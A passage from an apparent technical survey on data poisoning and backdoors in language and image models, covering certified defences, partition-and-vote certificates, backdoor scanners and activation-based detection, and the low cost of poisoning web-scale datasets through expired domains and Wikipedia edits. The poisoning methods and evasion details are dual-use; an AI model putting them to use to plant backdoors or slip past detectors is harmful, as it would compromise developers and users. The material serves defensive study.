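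Ren and colleagues didn't train a model on that selection, but in another experiment they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on data that included false statements, then measured its accuracy on a test of truthfulness. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they used the full pool of 5,500 examples, 500 of which were poison. It fell by 6.2 points when they used a selection of 825 examples, 200 of which were poison. Fewer poison samples did more damage when they made up a larger share of the data, as one would expect if the share matters more than the number. This is suggestive at best, since each result is an average over three seeds and the smaller drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

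The selected samples were probably no more harmful individually than the others. When the researchers replaced them with 200 random poison samples and kept the same clean data, accuracy fell by exactly as much, though they trained only one model this way. Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect of their attack depended on the proportion of poisoned data, since 2,000 poison samples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Both results come from attacks without a trigger, so they don't contradict the finding that backdoors need a nearly constant number of poison samples.

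The same selector can concentrate one kind of poison and remove another. DEITA, which rates the quality of examples, kept all 93 samples of insecure code in a pool of 1,488, and they made up 42% of the selected data. IFD, which favours examples that are difficult for a model, kept none of them. But IFD enriched poison that taught a model to refuse harmless requests sixfold, and the fine-tuned model refused 94% of the time, while DEITA slightly diluted this poison. Much of the enrichment came from tailoring the poison to IFD. Without tailoring, the enrichment was only 1.2-fold. For false statements, enrichment rose from 2.8-fold to 7.0-fold as IFD's scoring model grew from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters.

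Ren and colleagues propose keeping only examples that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly. This defence removed all the insecure code and reduced the enrichment of false statements from 3.6 to 0.67. It kept 90–96% of the valuable clean examples that the original selector would have chosen, whereas switching to the other selector kept only 51–60%.

They also test each supplier's data as a group, which can reveal an attack even if no single example looks suspicious. If the source made no difference, a supplier who provided 93 of the 1,488 examples would have about 14 among the 223 selected, so it would be almost impossible for all 93 to be selected by chance. The test needs reliable records of where the data came from, and it is less effective when an attacker uses several accounts. When the poison was divided among six suppliers, the test raised an alarm in 48% of trials with false statements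 and 34% of trials with insecure code.

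## Training methods that guarantee a limit on the damage

A filter that stops every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody has tried. Some training methods avoid this problem with a certificate, a proof that no attack using at most a stated number of poison samples can change a given prediction or push the error above a given bound.

A certificate applies only to the kind of tampering that the proof covers, such as added examples or changed labels. If there are more poison samples than the stated number, the model may or may not fail. A certificate for a single prediction doesn't show that the prediction is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer with and without the poison. A bound on average error doesn't protect any particular prediction, so a model with 1% error could still give the attacker's answer to the one question the attacker cares about.

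### Bounding the error after a filter

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a bound on average error for a defender who removes outliers and then trains a classifier on the rest. Suppose the clean data $D$ contain $n$ examples, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ more, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of all examples that would pass the filter. The loss is never negative, so a model's total loss on the clean data can't exceed its total loss on the clean data and poison together. Training finds the model for which this combined loss is lowest, so any other model $\theta$ has a combined loss at least as high. For that other model, the worst possible poison is $\varepsilon n$ copies of the one permitted example that it fits worst. Whatever the attacker does, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

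$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D} \ell(\theta; z) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in \mathcal F} \ell(\theta; z).$$

The bound holds for every $\theta$, so the defender can search for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest bound. The bound is low if some model fits the clean data well and does not have a high loss on any example that can pass the filter. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. The argument relies on two approximations: that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the filter removes no clean examples that matter much.

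Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised filter that knew the true average of each class and removed examples too far from it. On two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even when the poison equalled 30% of the clean data. The certified upper bounds on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. But on film reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%.

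The difference arises because the filter restricts poisoned digits more tightly than poisoned reviews. The averages for 1 and 7 are far apart compared with the distance between a typical image and its own class average, so an image that passes the filter can't lie deep inside the wrong class. The film reviews had 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most of these words are unrelated to whether a review is favourable. Ordinary reviews differ in many irrelevant words, so a filter that keeps ordinary reviews must allow large distances from the average. The attacker can then change the words that do matter and stay within the allowed distance. In the formula, the maximum loss over $\mathcal F$ is small for the digits and large for the reviews.

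In practice, a defender must estimate the class averages from data that may already be poisoned. With 30% poison, an attacker could shift these estimates enough to raise the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. Both tasks remained safe with up to 5% poison. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so the researchers recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed system. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training towards a poor solution instead of the overall minimum.

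### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to certify individual predictions that does work with neural networks:

1. Divide the training set into parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example according to its own content alone.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
3. Have all the models vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

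Adding or removing one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With $v_1$ votes for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the certificate is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

or sometimes one less, depending on how the defender breaks ties.

Suppose the training data is split into 1,000 parts, with one model trained on each, and 700 models vote for one answer and 200 for the runner-up. If 250 models switched from the first answer to the runner-up, the vote would be tied at 450 each, so the answer is certified against about 250 poison samples. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the same answer is certified against only about 125 alterations. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can't be certified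 against more than about 500 additions.

The certificate also works when the data already contain poison. If models trained on suspect data vote 700 to 200, removing up to about 250 poison samples would not have changed the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger alone doesn't cause errors in models trained on clean data. A prompt that contains a trigger gets its own vote and certificate, like any other input.

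The main disadvantage is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The median certificate in the table is the number of additions or removals at which the vote is still correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
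|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger certificate in principle, but it makes the individual models worse and the votes closer. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several models.

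The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a median certificate of 392 changed labels. This approach doesn't work for pretraining on text, because the model learns to predict the same text that the attacker can tamper with.

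Dividing a corpus of 260 billion tokens into 1,000 equal parts would leave each model with 260 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the whole corpus is enough for a model with 13 billion parameters, but each part is enough for only 13 million. The developer could train larger models on the parts with no more total computation than training one model of that size on the whole corpus. But each model would still learn from only a thousandth of the text, and every answer would require running all 1,000 models.

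The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single poison sample can change a model's vote. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough to install the gibberish backdoor. If small models trained on small parts were equally resistant, overturning a 700-to-200 vote would take more than 100 documents in each of about 250 parts, or over 25,000 in total. That resistance is not guaranteed, and the smallest corpus in those experiments was more than 20 times larger than one of these parts.

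*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a proof for attacks that change labels. The method calculates how many labels an attacker must change to switch each model's vote, then finds the fewest changes that would alter the overall result. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original answer, so the attacker must switch four votes. The ordinary certificate assumes that one changed label can switch a model, so it guarantees the result against three changed labels. If each model takes at least 40 changed labels to switch, the guarantee rises to 159. On CIFAR-10, the new method with the training data split into ten parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes than the ordinary method did with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely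 wide neural networks, an idealisation that is easier to analyse than real networks.

### How much poison any defence could tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that would apply to every defence. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which any suitable learning method can reliably get a particular input right. They conjecture that in a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than about

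$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poison samples, up to a constant factor. If an input takes 1,000 examples to learn, a training set of a million could tolerate roughly 1,000 poison samples, and a training set of two million roughly 2,000.

The argument starts from two possible sources of data that require different answers to the same input. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two sources. To answer correctly, a learner must tell the sources apart, so the number of examples it needs, $n$, is at least about $1/\delta$. An attacker can make $N$ examples from one source look exactly like $N$ examples from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of them. If $n$ is close to its minimum, that is about $N/n$ changes. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified classification problems, but not in general.

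Partition and vote comes close to this limit. If each part contains about $n$ examples, there are about $N/n$ parts, most models classify the input correctly, and the certificate is proportional to $N/n$. If the conjecture is correct, a defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor only by using a learning method that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this in practice by training each model on altered copies of its images, which made better use of small datasets. At similar accuracy, the certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

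In ordinary language-model training, the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor shows no such growth. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number was enough at every corpus size they tried. This is consistent with the conjecture, which limits the best possible defence and doesn't imply that ordinary training comes near that limit. Ordinary training fits one model to the whole corpus, and that model can learn a consistent pattern from 250 documents. With partition and vote, the same 250 documents could reach at most 250 of the 1,000 models. The constant count therefore seems to be a weakness of the usual training method rather than a limit on all methods.

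Whether the conjecture covers a rare trigger depends on how a model could learn the right response to it. If the right response is to ignore the trigger, a model can learn this from text that doesn't contain it, so $n$ is finite and the tolerable amount of poison should grow with the corpus. But if a model could learn the response only from examples containing the trigger, the situation would resemble a case that Wang and colleagues prove, in which the labels of different inputs are unrelated. With 1,000 equally common inputs, an attacker needs to change about $N/1{,}000$ examples, the number of times the target input appears. If such a trigger never appeared in clean text, there would be no finite $n$, and the conjecture wouldn't apply.

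The first description probably fits language models better, because a clean model usually carries on normally after an unfamiliar string. If so, a defence whose tolerance grows with the corpus could exist even for rare triggers. The conjecture also assumes a more powerful attacker than someone posting on the web, one who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

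The conjecture is about attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates attacks meant to raise the overall error, because a single set of poison samples may not be able to affect many different inputs at once. For this kind of damage, ordinary language-model training does seem to tolerate more poison as the corpus grows. In the experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

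$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate. If $C$ and $a$ stayed the same, doubling the corpus would double the amount of poison that causes a given loss of quality. In practice, both changed with model size and the length of training.

### The lowest possible error under a targeted attack

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how low the error can be when an attacker knows which input the model will face and can replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training set. If some rule in the class under consideration is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to

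$$d\,\eta,$$

where $d$ is the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This agrees with the $N/n$ conjecture. Learning such a rule to an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $d/\epsilon$ clean examples, so the tolerable share of poison, $1/n$, would be $\epsilon/d$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives $\epsilon = d\eta$.

The problem is harder if even the best rule makes mistakes. Consider a learner that sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. No learner can do better than 50% error here, but an attacker who knows the next toss can make this one wrong about 98% of the time. The numbers of heads and tails usually differ by less than 200, so changing 100 tosses, or 1%, is nearly always enough to reverse the majority. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every deterministic learner, some attack can raise the error to at least twice the best possible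 error.

Making the learner's predictions random greatly reduces the damage. Suppose the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of heads goes from 40% to 60%. Changing 1% of the tosses then shifts that probability by only 5 percentage points, and the error on a fair coin is about 55%. A more gradual rise would weaken the attacker further but make the learner worse at predicting biased coins.

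Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, show that the best compromise between these two costs adds an error of about

$$\sqrt{d\,\eta}$$

to that of the best rule, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 1$ and 1% poison, this is on the order of 10%, compared with 1% when a perfect rule exists. Surprisingly, the same rate is achievable even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before choosing the poison. Collecting more data doesn't remove the limit if the attacker controls the same share of it. For any learning method, there is a fixed source of data on which the extra error keeps returning to this level however large the training set becomes.

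Like Manoj and Blum's bound, these rates are of little use for large language models, because $d$ is so large. If $d$ were a billion, a poisoning rate of one in a million would give $d\eta = 1{,}000$, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The rates also describe the hardest possible data, and real text may be easier to protect.

### Certificates for language models

Changing an early token in a language model's answer can change everything after it. The number of possible answers is also enormous, and many differ only in harmless wording. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore certify two properties. Stability means the poison can't change the output, and validity means it can't produce a particular harmful output.

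Validity can be much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 500 models vote, with 220 votes for one answer, 200 for a harmless alternative, none for a harmful answer and the rest scattered among other answers. Switching about ten votes is enough to change the result, so the stability certificate is about ten. To make the harmful answer win, the attacker must put it ahead of both leading answers, which takes about 140 switched votes.

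The researchers tested this on a dataset of 50,000 examples that teach a model to call external software tools. They split it into 500 parts of 100 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of an OLMo model with about a billion parameters on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to change the vote to a different valid tool call. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

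Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest, made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so they would all inherit a backdoor from its pretraining corpus, and even a unanimous vote would offer no protection against it. Certifying the pretraining data the same way would require pretraining a separate model on each part of the corpus.

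The guarantees were weaker for training on pairs of better and worse answers. With 20 parts, the certificate can't exceed about ten samples. Ordinary voting guaranteed that, on average, about the first six tokens of an answer would stay the same against one poison sample, and half a token or less against nine. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) instead bounds the model's average performance when some of the preference data are corrupt, which doesn't certify any particular answer. For one type of corruption, its bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, whereas an earlier bound shrank only with the fourth root. A hundred times more data would therefore tighten the bound tenfold instead of about threefold.

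Ghitu and Wicker also tried a practical backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% against a vote of 20 models. The certificate can't explain this drop, because at that rate every part of the data almost certainly contained poison. One possible reason is that each voting model saw only a twentieth of the poison samples, although its poisoning rate was the same as the single model's. That would fit the evidence that the number of poison samples matters more than the rate for backdoors. However, each voting model also had less training overall, and voting may suppress a backdoor that works only some of the time.

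## Testing a trained model for backdoors

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data and has to look for backdoors in the model itself. The simplest method is to run many prompts and watch for bad outputs. If a fraction $q$ of the prompts contains the trigger, the chance that $m$ prompts all miss it is about $e^{-qm}$. As with documents inspected at random, a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once takes

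$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{q} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

prompts, or about 3,000 for a trigger that appears in one prompt in 1,000.

The model also has to respond to the trigger. If the backdoor fires on a share $s$ of triggered prompts, the tester needs about $3/(qs)$ prompts. Hu and colleagues' largest model produced the attacker's command on 50.9% of single tries with the file-path trigger and 1.8% with the rare string. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger ($q = 0.001$), the tester needs about 5,900 prompts for the file-path trigger and 167,000 for the rare string.

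If the trigger is a secret string, $q$ is effectively zero. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings, and a tester who tried a million random ones per second would need about 30 billion years for a 95% chance of finding the right one. Normal scores on clean tests are therefore almost no evidence against such a backdoor.

A backdoor is easier to find if it also responds to strings that resemble its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat a hostile sentence after a five-token string, then tried random fragments of that string. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded most often to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical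 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers. A tester could try every token in a model's vocabulary one at a time, but this would miss more precise backdoors, such as the one Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, which seldom responded to phrases similar to its trigger.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A tester who has the weights can narrow the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner around two observations: backdoored models tend to memorise their poison samples, and a trigger changes a model's internal computations in recognisable ways. The scanner works in four steps:

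1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. The continuations often reproduce training examples.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and compute a score.
4. Try the ten candidates with the lowest scores on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its output drastically.

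Apart from two corrections for degenerate outputs, the score of a candidate $x$ is

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. $A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, which the model handles largely on its own. $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the output is almost fixed. $D$ is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

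The scanner found most of the backdoors:

| Backdoor | Model | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | two public models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
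| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |
| None | clean models | 0 of 13 |

The method that reconstructs the trigger detected the backdoor in 36 of 41 models whose bad output was a fixed sentence, and in 5 of 6 whose bad output was insecure code. On four of the model families, BAIT, which reconstructs the bad output instead, detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors. It did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. ICLScan, which requires the tester to know the bad behaviour, detected 0% to 67%.

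Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. With no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but they used different weights and a different final test for each behaviour. For the fixed sentence, they checked whether answers to unrelated questions became similar, and for insecure code, whether the rate of vulnerabilities at least doubled. Neither test would detect a backdoor that inserted false medical claims, so a tester still needs some idea of what to look for.

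The poison was also unusually easy for the models to memorise. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned, whereas 250 poisoned documents in a large pretraining corpus may be one in a million. Dilution weakened memorisation in the Hubble experiments. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found weak evidence of memorised poison in a model with the trigger in only about 5% of its fine-tuning examples.

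A trigger defined by its meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, is harder to reconstruct than a fixed string. The research post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that recovered such triggers from the internals of models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Unusual activity inside the model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a clean model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on other prompts and ranks each prompt $x$ by the remaining difference,

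$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big\| h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$.

Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also tend to rank high, so the tester can find a clue without finding the trigger itself. In one model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about the books could point towards it. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the top ten scored 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. Even a clean model's ranking has a top ten, so a person has to judge whether those prompts reveal anything.

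A tester might not need such a comparison if different backdoors worked the same way inside a model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for common mechanisms in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave a clean 8-billion-parameter model and its backdoored versions the same triggered prompts and recorded which features changed most. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

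Some of these features also affected other backdoors, including one that made the model misjudge film reviews. Suppressing one feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another caused the same misjudgements on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The effects were much weaker when the researchers installed the backdoor by editing the weights directly.

The researchers then trained a classifier on one backdoor and used it, unchanged, to recognise prompts containing the triggers for other backdoors. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, which is too low to find rare triggers. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC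 of 0.81 would catch only about 3% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Higher figures come from easier tests. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from clean ones in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but it used known triggers to select the features. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 0.99 for a simple probe (a weighted sum of activations) but warns that the result may not carry over to other models. Mahmoud and colleagues tried two versions of such a probe on their backdoors and got AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74.

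These classifiers also recognise triggered *prompts*, not backdoored models. An operator could use one to monitor a deployed model, but it won't reveal a backdoor to a tester who never runs a triggered prompt.

### Recovering the trigger rule from examples

A trigger can be a rule that countless inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing, so blocking one input doesn't stop the attacker from producing another. The worst case for a defender would be a rule that works like a digital signature, where the attacker can produce new inputs that satisfy the rule at will, but nobody else can work out the rule from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't install such a rule through the labels of poisoned data.

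Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each according to $V$, and trains the model to give the bad output on those labelled 1. The proof requires that the rule affect training only through these labels, and that the triggers used later come from the same distribution. Write $S$ for the labelled sample, $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ for the resulting model, and $B(M, x)$ for a check that returns 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ fires on $x$. Then

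$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is a prediction of whether $x$ is a trigger. If the backdoor fails to fire on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the prediction is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore learn the rule by running the same procedure that installed the backdoor, with the same chance of getting an accurate copy. The copy is another backdoored model rather than a readable description of the rule, but the defender can use it to screen prompts.

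Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can install it with poisoned training data. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have come from the labels. Kaneko notes that existing cryptographic backdoors use other methods, such as writing the rule directly into the weights or tampering with the randomness used in training.

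The first experiment tested both halves of the argument on four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Attacker and defender used equal numbers of examples, and guessing would give 50% accuracy:

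| Rule | Poison samples | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% |
| Easy | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

In the second experiment, each trigger was a set of up to ten strings, and a prompt had to contain all of them to count as a trigger. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before, and recorded the smallest that gave 95% accuracy. The medians of these smallest sizes for attacker and defender were the same or one step apart. A third experiment used published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, and the defender came within 2 percentage points of the attacker's accuracy on each.

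All this assumes that the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers. Kaneko states this assumption and distinguishes recovering a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. A developer who trained on poisoned data has the attacker's examples but doesn't know which they are. If a fraction $q$ of prompts are triggers, collecting 250 triggered prompts by sampling would take about $250/q$ prompts, or 250 million if $q$ is one in a million. The defender would also have to recognise the bad output each time.

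The second experiment relaxed the assumption by using PICCOLO, an existing trigger-reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers. Each was then labelled by whether it activated the backdoor. This worked as well as using the true labels for rules with one or two strings, but took about three times as many examples for rules with three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact bad output as its target, which a defender who only suspects a backdoor wouldn't know.

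The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have logs of triggered prompts and want to stop the attacker from inventing new ones. If the trigger is a single fixed string, investigators could identify it from a few such prompts without the theorem.

### A test for someone who knows the secret

A person who planted the trigger has no search to do. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, use this to let a data owner check whether someone trained a model on her data. Before publishing the data, she picks a secret prompt and a secret response made of random tokens. She then adds poison samples that contain neither, optimised so that training on them changes the model in much the same way as training on the secret would. (Kaneko's proof doesn't cover such poison, because it comes from a different distribution than the secret prompt.)

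To test a model, she enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's $\ell$ most likely guesses for each token of the response, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. The null hypothesis is that the model never trained on her data. Since she drew the response at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token then has a chance of exactly $\ell/V$ of being among the guesses. For a response of $L$ tokens, the chance of at least $t$ hits is

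$$p = \sum_{i=t}^{L} \binom{L}{i} \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^i \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{L-i}.$$

With 20 guesses from 50,000 tokens, the chance of a hit by luck is 0.0004 per token. For a 10-token response, the chance of one or more hits is 0.4%, and the chance of three or more is about $120 \times 0.0004^3$, or 8 in a billion.

She doesn't need clean models for comparison, as she would in a permutation test, because the probability comes from her own random choice and holds for any model. To convince anyone else, though, she must prove that she chose the secret before seeing the model's output.

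Bouaziz and colleagues planted four secrets with five-token responses in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The poison made up under 500,000 of the 10 billion tokens (less than 0.005%), and the test gave a p-value of about $10^{-55}$. On six benchmarks, the poisoned models of that size scored within 2 points of the clean one. However, a standard quality classifier rated every poison sample as low quality, so a developer who used one could have removed them all.

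A defender who doesn't know the secret can't run this test. The secret prompts were 256 tokens long, which allows about $10^{1203}$ possibilities, and a negative result for one prompt doesn't rule out a backdoor on the others. The defender also can't try a random prompt and treat the model's output as the secret response. The response would then depend on the model's guesses, so every token would count as a hit, even in a clean model.

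## How the two sides' budgets respond to each other

A defender who can't reliably find a backdoor in a finished model has good reason to make poison hard to plant. The difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can add material to a training set and how much of it the developer removes. The two sides also react to each other. For example, a better filter forces the attacker to plant more poison, and larger amounts are easier for an inspector to find.

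### What it costs to get poison into a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each of ten public image datasets for no more than $60 a year. These datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses lapse over time, and whoever takes them over controls what later users receive. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures. In a private simulation with a $1,000 budget, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

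The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia's downloadable copies comes from the same study. It is a share of articles, not of words, and converting it to a little under 0.3% of Dolma, the early OLMo corpus, assumes that the attacker replaces whole articles of average length. Carlini and colleagues also expect that blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep anyone from reaching 6.5%. These objections matter less if an attacker needs only 250 documents. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% is more than 390,000 articles, and 250 is less than a thousandth of that.

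Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Six of the ten datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The check also rejects many good pictures. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard 62% of the available pictures, most of which had probably just been resized or re-encoded.

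For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each copy for a day so that it could include editors' later corrections. They estimated that this would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay, so an attacker would need five times as many edits.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used expired addresses to poison two of the datasets, and found none. Only one address fitted the pattern, and it was serving advertisements.

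### Activist campaigns

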